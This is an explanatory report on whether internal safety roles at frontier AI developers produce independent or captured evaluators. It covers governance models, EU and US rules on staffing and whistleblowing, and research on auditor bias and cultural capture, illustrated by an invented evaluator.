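# Do required internal AI safety roles produce independent evaluators or captured ones?

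## What would make an internal safety role independent, and what would make it captured?

An internal safety role is a job inside an artificial intelligence (AI) company that involves assessing, monitoring or auditing the risks of the company's own models. These jobs matter most at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Some developers created these jobs on their own initiative, but developers also increasingly face mandates, which are rules that require or strongly press them to do so. A mandate can be a law, a code that firms follow to show they comply with a law, or a voluntary pledge. Banks and accountants have had similar rules for decades. The worry in all these fields is that the company pays the person who checks it, and that an unwelcome finding can delay a product colleagues have worked on for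 months.

### What an evaluator does before a release

Evaluators begin during training by testing "snapshots" of the model taken at several points. These include a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because a model's refusals may hide its knowledge of pathogens. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 illustrates the work with its biological tests. In red teaming exercises, specialists tried to plan a catastrophe with the model's help, then scored that help from 0 to 4. The model also took automated tests, and on two long virology tasks it scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable.

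Someone then has to decide whether the scores cross a threshold. Anthropic uses two here, one for giving people with basic technical training significant help with known weapons and a higher one for replacing the rare experts needed for a novel weapon. It treated the model as over the first and under the second, and admitted some uncertainty. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it a zero. In a separate test of whether the model could run influence campaigns, the score fell in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed that result as inconclusive, partly because the test used simulated people as targets. Each of these decisions may well be right, but each required judgment, and Anthropic ran most of the evaluations behind them in-house.

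### The three lines model

Many industries divide risk management by the three lines model, which separates those who run a risky activity, those who monitor its risks, and internal auditors who check both. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies this division to AI companies. The first line includes a research lead who builds an AI model and decides to offer it only through a controlled interface. The second might be a risk team that counts incidents and challenges the research lead's precautions. The third is internal audit, which the firm employs but which reports to the board on whether controls work. An auditor might look for ways researchers could get around a policy that requires them to assess a model's effects on society.

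In the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the international body for internal auditors, the first two lines belong to management and only the third, internal audit, is outside it. A diagram in IIA-Australia's *Factsheet CAE Roadblocks 2026* (2026) shows this division. The IIA kept the division when it revised the model in July 2026. It also reaffirmed in its *Statements of Position* that a head of audit who takes on second-line duties needs safeguards to protect the audit unit's independence.

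Under this scheme, most people who test models before release do first-line or second-line work, without an auditor's independence from management. Few developers seem to have had internal auditors. Schuett found in 2022 that medium-sized AI research labs usually had no internal audit team. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) still saw little evidence that internal or external assurance extended beyond particular models and technical controls to company governance, such as who can override a release decision and whether warnings reach management.

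### Where independence comes from

Independence is the ability to reach and report an unwelcome conclusion without the firm controlling the result or punishing the person. It has several sources, and someone can have one without the rest.

Most accounts start with appointment and dismissal. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, took the US Federal Reserve as a model. Its leaders serve staggered 14-year terms, the law protects them from dismissal without cause, and interest on securities it holds funds the institution. Caputo also examined OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which received the evaluators' findings and advised the company's leadership. The chief executive appointed its members after consulting the board, membership rotated every year, and no written rule protected members from removal. The board depended on this group to learn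 of dangers, so in effect the chief executive chose the people whose information was supposed to help the board check the chief executive. Caputo proposed that the board ratify appointments and that the company set aside safety funding that does not depend on its growth.

Pay and promotion influence evaluators less visibly than dismissal, which is rare. An evaluator whose bonus or share value rises with a successful launch has a stake in the verdict, even if no manager mentions it.

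The reporting line determines who hears bad news first, but a more independent line can leave reviewers with less access to information. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and had given subjects such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that the research leaders for these subjects all report to its head of safety. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) presents both accounts and a fair case for each arrangement. A central team can end up far from the engineers, filing warnings that nobody acts on, whereas reviewers who sit among the engineers see more but answer to people with a product to ship. If a separate team goes quiet, outsiders at least know which group to ask about.

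A firm can also limit the information its safety staff receive. Schuett reports a complaint from banking that second-line staff may not realise they see only what the first line chooses to show them. Gomez and colleagues list what an auditor might need, including organisation charts, incident records, staff interviews, logs and code. They add that deeper technical access improves the checks but increases the risk of leaks, which is one reason firms prefer to keep the work in-house.

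Another factor is the right to publish. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework, the company publishes reports on the risks of its models, with some redactions, and aims to have credible, independent outsiders review them. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, has had the power to request such a review and to approve or reject the reviewers Anthropic selects. This gives someone other than management a say over who the outside reviewers are, but it doesn't directly make the company's own evaluators more independent.

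Finally, independence depends on where an evaluator could work next. If only a handful of companies hire for their skills, an evaluator who embarrasses one company may fear losing the chance to work at any of them. Someone who could move to a university or a government institute is freer to challenge their employer.

### Capture and the things that look like it

The word "capture" comes from the study of government regulators. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it as regulation "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's, through the industry's own intent and action. Their definition is deliberately strict because they think people diagnose capture far too readily. For example, in 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railroad president that the new commission regulating railroads would come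 to share the railroads' view as it got older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that one interested observer predicted it.

For a reviewer inside a company, the definition of capture has to drop the requirement of intent. Capture here means a steady tilt in a reviewer's judgment or conduct toward the interests of the firm or industry under review. Cultural capture, for instance, works through shared identity, status and relationships, without bribes or threats. The rest of the Carpenter and Moss standard still applies. Anyone alleging capture has to explain what a sound reviewer would have concluded and show repeated departures from it in the firm's favour, not just that the firm liked the verdict.

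Incompetence is easy to mistake for capture. Schuett's summary of what went wrong in banks' second lines includes both, since some staff were too close to the profit-seekers and others lacked the skill to challenge them. The direction of a reviewer's errors only partly helps to tell the two apart. An incompetent reviewer should also raise false alarms, but a badly built test of an AI model usually fails to find a dangerous ability, so incompetence also favours release. A better sign of capture is a double standard, in which the reviewer accepts weak evidence that a model is safe but demands strong evidence that it is not.

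An evaluator who agrees with the company may be honest rather than captured, since sometimes the model really is safe enough. The agreement is more convincing when someone with less at stake reaches the same view. METR, an outside research organisation, tested Mythos 5.1, and its findings were consistent with Anthropic's low estimate of the risk from automated AI research. It also helps if the evaluators wrote down beforehand which result would change their minds. Anthropic's 0.80 mark was such a line, and the company reported that the model crossed it. But this was easy to admit, because the company was already treating earlier models as over the relevant threshold, with safeguards to match.

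A reviewer can be independent and still be overruled by management. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommended safeguards, the company's leadership could approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversaw the decision. A group that recommends delay has acted independently even if leadership rejects the recommendation and releases the model. Reviewers who are overruled repeatedly, however, may stop objecting and become captured.

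Carpenter and Moss distinguish weak capture, where regulation still does some net good, from strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a wholesale replacement. An internal safety role could be strongly captured if outsiders took a lack of warnings from it as evidence of safety and relaxed their own checks.

### Detection, reporting and action

In financial auditing the classic definition of quality, which Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng (2021), in *Measuring Audit Quality*, trace to DeAngelo (1981), is the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. A safety check needs a third step, because a firm can read a report and do nothing. The chance that a check leads to a fix is therefore

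detection × reporting × action,

where reporting means telling someone with the power to act, and each rate applies only to the problems that survived the step before.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has 100 serious problems. An insider finds 80 of them and reports 40% of those, or 32. An outsider finds only 40 but reports 90% of those, or 36. If the firm acts on the same share of each set of reports, the outsider protects the public slightly better despite missing three times as many problems.

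Firms need not treat the two alike, however, and the answer is sensitive to this:

| Share of reports the firm acts on (invented) | Fixes through the insider | Fixes through the outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Half of each | 16 | 18 |
| 75% of the insider's, 50% of the outsider's | 24 | 18 |
| 50% of the insider's, 80% of the outsider's | 16 | 29 |

The middle row might describe a company whose engineers trust a colleague who knows the system and speaks up early enough to change it. In the bottom row, the outsider can publish or go to a regulator, and the firm responds when she does. The insider does better than the outsider whenever the firm acts on the insider's reports at more than 1.125 times (36 divided by 32) the rate at which it acts on the outsider's.

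Small changes in reporting also matter. If job protection raised the insider's reporting rate from 40% to 45%, she would match the outsider's 36 reports; at 60%, she would make 48. Combining the two roles would help more. An outsider who could read everything the insider had found, and still reported 90% of it, would make 72 reports. This works only if the insider keeps honest records and the firm hands them over.

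The arithmetic leaves out false alarms, which waste time and damage credibility, and problems that an insider gets fixed informally, without a report. It also counts every problem equally, which may make the insider look more effective than she is. Suppose ten of the hundred problems are grave, and she stays silent about most of those because reporting them would delay the launch. She could make 32 reports and mention only one grave problem, while an outsider who reported grave problems at the same rate as others would raise three or four.

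### What evidence could settle it

Nobody has these rates for AI companies, and they are hard to estimate because firms choose whom they appoint. A careful company may hire more safety staff and also have fewer accidents, without the first causing the second. Another company may hire just as many because it recently had a scandal. A simple comparison of firms with and without such staff can therefore make the staff look more or less effective than they are.

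The other obstacle is that successes mostly leave little public record. In early August 2026 OpenAI slowed work on a model after finding that its hacking abilities had reached the company's own critical threshold. Some check evidently worked, but as TNW noted, OpenAI has not said who made the decision. Failures are better documented. Rajgopal and colleagues collected cases of weak audits from 141 enforcement releases by the US securities regulator and 153 class-action lawsuits that courts had not dismissed, though they acknowledge that the sample is not random and that audit quality itself cannot be observed.

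Randomised studies deserve the most weight because the researcher assigns the arrangement at random instead of letting the firm choose it. Schuett considers them infeasible for organisational reforms, which is probably true of a whole company's structure but less obviously true of a single feature, such as who picks and pays an inspector. Natural experiments come next. For example, if a law binds only firms above a certain size, researchers can compare firms just above the line with those just below it. Correlations are much weaker evidence. Schuett cites a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinationals in Germany, in which managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units. But auditors tend to go where risk is highest, where some improvement might have come anyway, and the fall in risk was perceived rather than measured. Schuett found no high-quality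 study of whether the three lines model as a whole reduces risk, although 75% of the internal auditors in a large 2015 survey said their organisations used it.

Case histories are the best evidence of how something happens, though the weakest evidence of how often. One well-documented case can show that a warning reached the board but led to no action, which a regression on staff numbers would not reveal. Schuett doubts that findings from other industries carry over neatly to companies built around research, with risks broader than those of most products, so a clean experiment on bookkeepers may deserve less weight here than its design alone would justify. A study's value also depends heavily on what it counts. The number of safety officers a firm has appointed is easy to find, but it doesn't measure whether problems are detected, reported or acted on.

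## What do AI rules require companies to staff?

Five sets of rules affect who checks AI models inside the companies that build them: a European code of practice, state laws in California and New York, an accord that six companies signed at the White House, and a bill in the US Congress. Only the European code describes specific roles and restricts who may hold them. The American rules mostly let each company design its own arrangements and rely on publicity, outside auditors or the company's word.

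### The European code

Companies can use the voluntary Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI to show they comply with the European Union's AI Act. The Code's safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models, and the independent experts who led the drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text. The staffing rules are in Commitment 8, which has three parts, called measures.

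Measure 8.1 divides responsibility for "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale dangers specific to these models. A board committee or another suitable independent body oversees how the company manages the risk. The other three roles follow the three lines model. The executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research, are responsible for managing it and delegate parts of that responsibility to their managers. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work and conducts risk assessments. Someone such as a head of internal audit, supported by an audit unit "or equivalent", tells the board whether the arrangement is adequate.

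Under Measure 8.1, the executive who monitors the risk must not also be responsible for research or product development. No other rule discussed here separates the two jobs as explicitly. This removes one conflict of interest, but a chief risk officer would still normally work under the chief executive. The measure also doesn't cover who appoints her, who can dismiss her or whether her pay rises with the share price. Caputo found the same gaps in OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

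The posts are also not strictly compulsory. The core of Measure 8.1 only requires companies to define responsibilities clearly and allocate them in a way that suits their structure, with internal audit included "if available". The specific posts appear in a list of arrangements that follows. If a company adopts everything on the list, as appropriate to its risks, the measure is "presumed to be fulfilled", which lawyers call a safe harbour. A company without a chief risk officer could still comply, but it would have to persuade the regulator that its own arrangement fulfils the measure. Most companies will probably find it cheaper to adopt the list.

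A company that copies the list still has choices. A sub-committee can provide the assurance instead of a head of audit, and the company brings in outside assurance only "as appropriate". Smaller companies have lighter versions of each role, such as a single board member in place of a committee.

Under Measure 8.2, the people in these roles must have appropriate staff, money, computing power and access to information. The information requirement addresses the complaint from banking that risk staff see only what the business chooses to show them. Under another part of the Code, the company sends the EU's AI Office a report before or soon after releasing a model, describing the access and resources its internal evaluation team had. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, METR, 2026) notes that the Code recommends at least 20 business days with a model before release. The AI Office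 could learn from the company's report if its evaluators had less time than that.

Measure 8.3 addresses the independence of internal staff as part of a "healthy risk culture". The Code gives seven examples of what such a culture might look like. One is incentives and "sufficient independence" for the staff who assess risk, and another is not retaliating against people who take information about these risks to the authorities. Kodama and Chen present both as commitments, but the Code lists them as examples joined by "and/or", so a company could miss one and still argue that its culture is healthy. The Code is much stricter about external evaluators. To count as independent, they must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and must reach conclusions free from its control.

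OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the chapter. Meta declined, but it must still comply with the AI Act and show by other means that it does. According to the European Commission's guidelines, companies that don't sign may face more requests for information. Signatories were supposed to follow the Code from August 2025, a year before the Commission was due to begin enforcement. Under Article 101 of the Act, fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

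Enforcement is only a few months old, so it is too early to know how strictly the Commission will interpret words like "appropriate" and "suitable". That may depend on how many specialists it can hire. When the Code came out in 2025, the experts who led the drafting praised the AI Office's staff but urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. They also warned that urgent deadlines left nobody free to follow developments at the frontier. A short-staffed regulator can confirm that a company has a chief risk officer far more easily than it can find out whether she could stop a release.

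### California and New York

California's SB 53, the first American law on the safety of frontier models, took effect on January 1, 2026, a little over a year after the governor vetoed a stricter bill (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025). Its fuller duties apply to "large" developers, meaning those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year that have trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations.

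The law requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it handles a list of topics, but it doesn't create any posts. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the topics include the use of outside assessors and the "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries out the framework. The company decides what those practices are.

But a company has to follow its framework once it has published it, and each violation can cost up to $1 million. If a developer promises that an internal audit unit will review every release, California can fine it for skipping a review, but it is hard to see what would breach a promise of "appropriate governance". The law therefore gives cautious company lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. Publication also gives companies a reason to be specific, because journalists, customers and rivals can compare the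 documents.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as quite similar to SB 53, with two main differences. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and must write more detailed frameworks, which should leave less room for vague promises.

### Protection for staff who speak up

California's law does more than the European code to stop companies from punishing safety staff for doing their jobs, and a safety role is worth little without that protection. The law protects employees responsible for assessing or managing risk when they report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself. They need reasonable cause for their belief, but don't have to be right. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or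 a colleague with the power to investigate, and the company can't use a contract to stop them.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation and on what the company has done. The updates make it harder for a firm to shelve a report. Employers must also give employees written notice of these rights every year and have them acknowledge it, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California expands whistleblower retaliation protections for employees in the AI sector* (2025). Luskin's *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* (2025) criticises the law but credits it with recognising that employees need a secure channel and regular reminders of their rights.

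The protection doesn't cover employees who go to journalists, and its first ground doesn't cover most of what an evaluator might object to. If she thinks her team had too little time, or that the summary for the board left out an awkward result, she may have no specific catastrophe to point to. The second ground can help, because breaking the published framework breaks the law. If the framework promised 20 days of testing and the company allowed five, the law would protect an evaluator who reported it. A more precise framework therefore lets her safely report more, which gives the company another reason to keep it vague.

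A separate California law protects any employee who reports a breach of state or federal law to the government or to a superior, so staff outside the risk team have some protection too.

Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblowing Directive has given enforceable protection to employees whose contracts fall under EU law. This does little for an evaluator who works in San Francisco under a Californian contract. The experts who led the Code's drafting had called whistleblower protection a gap in the law and recommended a dedicated reporting channel at the AI Office, which now has an online tool for whistleblowers.

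None of these laws can do much about subtler punishment. The Code's example of non-retaliation covers negative evaluations and hostile working conditions as well as dismissal, but an evaluator whose manager stops inviting her to important meetings would struggle to prove retaliation.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term that Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". The signatories committed to four layers of checks. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the wording:

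1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
2. The company empowers an internal team to ensure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the people who carry out the other three layers, receives their reports and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

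The fourth layer is the best feature of this design because if the internal team reports directly to a board committee, a head of research or a chief executive can't easily keep bad news from the board. The committee also has a duty to act, which many systems of checks neglect. The second layer is harder to judge because its team both tests the controls and makes sure problems get fixed, so it may end up checking its own repairs. The wording reported by Webindia123 includes no terms for the team's appointment, pay or dismissal, and doesn't define "independent" for the auditor or the committee.

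The accord also creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), which reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The signatories acknowledged that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished.

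The accord could gain some force without Congress if a signatory wrote the four layers into its California framework, because the state could then fine the signatory for dropping them.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American proposal is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on July 23, 2026, with Democrat Lori Trahan among its five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). They drew it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). It is not law. As of September 17, none of the eleven AI bills that House committees approved over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*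 (2026).

The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) assigns more duties to larger companies. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

The bill would require every large developer to publish a framework, much as in California, and to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had followed that framework. The auditor would also have to assess the company's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the framework. This is the closest the bill comes to requiring an internal safety role. It doesn't define "empowerment", so the auditor would have to decide how thoroughly to check it. They might ask whether the person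 has a budget, can reach the board and has ever delayed a release, or they might only look for a name on an organisation chart.

Two provisions in the bill could make the audit more demanding. The company would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, so outsiders could see how thorough the audit was. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would also write regulations setting minimum requirements for the frameworks, including their governance practices. These could name specific posts, as the European code does, or leave that choice to companies.

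Very large developers would also need an outside verifier, a government-licensed "independent verification organization". While the auditor checks whether the company kept its promises, the verifier judges whether the promises and safeguards are good enough, based on whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two honest experts could easily disagree about that, which leaves plenty of room for bias towards the client.

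To counter this, the bill would require a verifier, as a condition of its licence, to demonstrate its independence from the AI industry, report where its money comes from and audit its own staff and leadership for ties to the industry. It would lose the licence if a later change compromised its independence. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on how independent the verifiers are. The Under Secretary would settle most of the details by regulation, such as whether someone who left OpenAI last year could assess OpenAI.

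Under Section 5, the verifier would have access to unredacted records, systems and staff, somewhat like an embedded evaluator, and would have to disclose any material limits on that access. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the company at the same time, which leaves the company less opportunity to soften the findings first. The company would then have 14 days to describe its planned fixes, and the verifier another seven to give a signed opinion on whether they were adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company would send the government its response along with that opinion. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

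A company that refused access or missed these filings would face penalties of up to $1 million a day. But section 5 has no penalty for rejecting the verifier's advice. If a developer honestly reported that it intended to do very little, and the verifier called this inadequate, no fine would automatically follow. Unless the regulations made certain fixes compulsory, the pressure to act would come from publicity and the threat of an emergency order.

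The bill does give verifiers a good reason to report problems. A verifier can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to fall short, unless it had identified the failure and recommended an adequate fix. Verifiers might therefore write defensive reports that mention every conceivable flaw, but too many warnings are probably less dangerous here than too few. Lawsuits would add little pressure, since a licensed verifier would be liable only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

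The biggest weakness is that the developer picks the verifier. Section 5 doesn't limit how long one verifier can serve the same company or stop the company from replacing a verifier after a harsh report. Very few developers would meet the $10 billion threshold, so losing one of them could cost a verifier much of its income. The annual auditor faces slightly tighter financial rules. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but the company still chooses whom to hire the next year.

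The bill does much less for the company's own staff. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* mentions no protection for employees who raise concerns. Members of the public could report serious incidents to the government in confidence, and employees presumably could too, but with no promise that they would keep their jobs.

The bill might even weaken existing whistleblower protection. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency, auditing and incident reporting about catastrophic risk, and its sponsors name SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law, SB 315, as targets. California's general whistleblower law would probably survive, because the bill preserves laws that apply to everyone. The special protection for AI risk staff is less certain to survive, because it is part of a statute the sponsors want to displace, though it isn't strictly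 a rule about transparency, audits or incidents.

| Instrument | Roles inside the company | Outside check | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Board committee, executives who own the risk, a separate risk executive, internal audit; other arrangements possible | External evaluators for most new models | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law; enforcement due from August 2026 |
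| California's SB 53 | Whatever governance the company describes in its framework | Company describes its use of outside assessors | Law since January 1, 2026; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53, in a more detailed framework | Similar to SB 53 | Law, in effect from January 1, 2027 |
| White House Accord | Internal checking team and independent board committee | Independent auditor or evaluator | Voluntary pledge; no penalty |
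| FRONTIER Act | Company's own governance, with an audit of how far it empowers senior staff | Annual auditor; licensed verifier for the largest developers | Bill; up to $1 million per violation per day if passed |

### What companies had before the rules

Some of these roles existed before anyone required them. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a board committee already oversaw safety decisions, and most large developers had teams that tested models before release. Internal audit was much rarer. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies, and seven received zero for internal audit. By then the Code had applied to its signatories for four months, but the Commission could not yet enforce it, and SB 53 would not take effect until the following month. The result fits the earlier findings of Schuett and of Gomez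 and colleagues.

A zero doesn't prove that a company had no auditors, because the researchers scored documents rather than organisations. Some of these companies may have had auditors who checked the accounts but never looked at a model. For judging AI safety, that is much the same as having no auditors, since an auditor who has never examined a model evaluation can't tell the board whether to trust it.

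The European list therefore requires the most change in the third line, where many companies would be starting almost from nothing. A company can appoint a head of audit in a few months, but finding auditors who understand how to test a frontier model will take longer. The obvious candidates are the company's own researchers, who would then be auditing their former colleagues. Higher scores in a future survey would also be hard to interpret, because companies now have legal reasons to describe these roles in their frameworks and some of the improvement could come from better paperwork.

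## How do reviewers come to see things the company's way?

Ruth, an invented evaluator at a frontier developer, tests whether a new model can break into computer networks without human help. The company hopes to release the model in three weeks. If the model succeeds in six or more of her 20 simulated attacks, the company has to add safeguards before releasing it, which would cause a delay. The model succeeds in three and fails in 11. In the other six, the testing software crashes before the attack is over. Ruth could count the crashes as failures and report that the model is below the threshold. Or she could repair the software and run those six again, which would use up most of the time left.

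Nobody has threatened Ruth or offered her anything, and she took the job because she worries about AI. Even so, researchers in psychology, law and sociology have described several ways that someone like her could come to favour the company while believing she is being fair. Their evidence comes mostly from accountants, bank supervisors and employment disputes, so applying it to AI companies involves some guesswork.

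### Taking a side

*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) argues that professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. In their moral seduction theory, when a role gives someone a reason to want a particular answer, arguments for it come to mind more easily than arguments against it, and she checks welcome evidence less carefully than unwelcome evidence. She ends up believing her conclusion, whereas people often picture a biased auditor as someone who knows the truth and hides it for money.

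*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether taking a side has this effect. In the first experiment, 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms read about five accounting problems that the rules did not clearly settle. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor. The company's auditors approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the investor's auditors, a gap of roughly 0.4 standard deviations. Both groups had unusual reasons to be careful, because the consent form they signed had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. However, when the auditors worked out their own figures, the difference between the two groups was not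 statistically significant. And because the problems had no agreed answer, the results don't show whether the company's auditors were too lenient or the investor's too harsh.

The second experiment did have a benchmark, because eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company for sale at $14 million. The researchers recruited 112 people in Pittsburgh, mostly in their twenties, and put them in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same information about the company. Each agent advised their client, then privately gave the experimenter an estimate of the company's value. The researchers asked the agents to be as impartial as they could and paid an extra $3 to any agent who came within $3 million of the professors' figure. The sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents $9.8 million. That gap is large, about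 1.2 standard deviations, and better information can't explain it because both sides had read the same pages.

The agents knew that their roles had influenced them, but they underestimated how much. On average, the sellers' agents thought they had gone about $0.9 million too high and the buyers' agents about $0.1 million too low, which accounts for only $1 million of a gap of nearly $8 million.

The size of the bias did not depend significantly on how the agents were paid. Some received a flat fee, some received a share of the client's gains, and some hoped the client would reward them with future business. Moore and colleagues suggest that money gives people an obvious excuse for taking a side, so they have less need to convince themselves that the side is right. If so, a safety evaluator who works for the mission might be more prone to this bias than one who works for the salary. But with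 56 agents split across three pay schemes and two sides, each group had only about nine people, and the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It provides little evidence about whether shares in an AI company would sway the person testing its models.

Counting a reviewer's objections can be a misleading way to measure independence. In the experiment's public advice, agents hoping for future business endorsed their client's valuation without changes only 17% of the time, compared with about half the time for other agents. But in two-thirds of their suggested changes, they told the client to be even more demanding.

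A third experiment, again with 112 people, varied how well agents knew their clients. Some never met them, some sat beside them and exchanged only paperwork, and some first spent a few minutes chatting about their home towns and hobbies. The two sides again disagreed, at $16.5 million and $11.3 million, and closeness made no significant difference. Agents who never met their clients seemed about $2 million less biased, but that could have been chance. A short chat is also a poor test of how years of working together would affect agents.

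None of the participants risked punishment for fraud, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that some may simply have wanted their private figures to match their public ones. Unlike Ruth, the agents also had an openly partisan job. Her position would be closer to theirs if she had helped design the model's safeguards or write the case for releasing it. In auditing, the accounting scholar Mark Nelson wanted more data before any reform. Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied in *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* that doing nothing was the greater risk.

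If the theory is right, Ruth's trouble starts when she fails to notice a problem. She remembers that the model seemed lost before several of the crashes, so counting them as failures feels reasonable to her. If the crashes had made the model look dangerous, she would probably have checked the software that afternoon. Whistleblower laws can't help here, because she has no concern to report.

### Identity, status and relationships

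Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, American bank regulators repeatedly adopted positions that the banks favoured, and most of them seem to have believed they were serving the public. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the law professor James Kwak (2014) offers cultural capture as part of the explanation. He argues that regulators are more likely to accept a view when it comes from people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, or people in their social circle.

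The evidence on identity comes largely from experiments that sort strangers into groups on a trivial basis. Participants trust members of their own group more and give them more money. Real groups behave similarly. Officers in a Swiss military training programme were randomly assigned to platoons, and they trusted members of their own platoon more than members of others. In 2010, staff from the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau visited a large bank, where an executive introduced himself to a man he took for one of them. The man replied, "No, I'm one of you," although he worked for the agency that already supervised the bank.

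Status can influence people even when it has nothing to do with the question. In one experiment, researchers gave some participants stars, supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz but in fact more or less at random, and other players then offered them a larger share of a sum of money. Kwak also mentions a society in which people listen more to great turtle hunters on public affairs. Before the financial crisis, regulators who couldn't follow the mathematics of new risk models had to choose between older rules that everyone knew were crude and models that famous economists supported. Deferring to the economists was a reasonable shortcut, and it also let the regulators feel up to date.

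People also behave differently when someone they will meet again is watching. A study of supermarket cashiers found that a cashier's speed depended on the speed of the colleagues directly behind her, who could see her work, but not if their shifts rarely overlapped. The blogger Steve Randy Waldman left a friendly meeting at the US Treasury more sympathetic to the officials, and concluded that he had been "corrupted, a little". According to Kwak, apart from cookies, attendees of a similar meeting received nothing of value.

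Kwak expects cultural capture to matter most when reviewers resemble the people they review, the industry has high status and an admirable purpose, the two sides mix socially, and the issues are technical. Frontier AI companies fit this description at least as well as banks do. An internal evaluator is even less separate from the company than a bank regulator is from a bank, because she works for the company she evaluates. Job protection wouldn't remove this influence. Kwak suggests that industries rely on it more when bribes and similar inducements become harder to use.

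These pressures could affect what Ruth reports. Suppose she mentions the six crashes to the researcher who led the model's training, whom she likes and admires. He tells her they are almost certainly irrelevant. He knows far more than she does about the model, though perhaps not about attacks on networks. In her summary for the executives, she writes that the model "did not reach the threshold", and she puts the crashes in an appendix. The summary is accurate, but an executive who reads only that won't learn that six of the tests didn't finish.

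A shared outlook can also block action. In 2005 the economist Raghuram Rajan told the Federal Reserve's main policy conference that financial liberalisation was making the system less stable. The Fed's vice chair and a former Treasury secretary criticised him strongly, and policy did not change.

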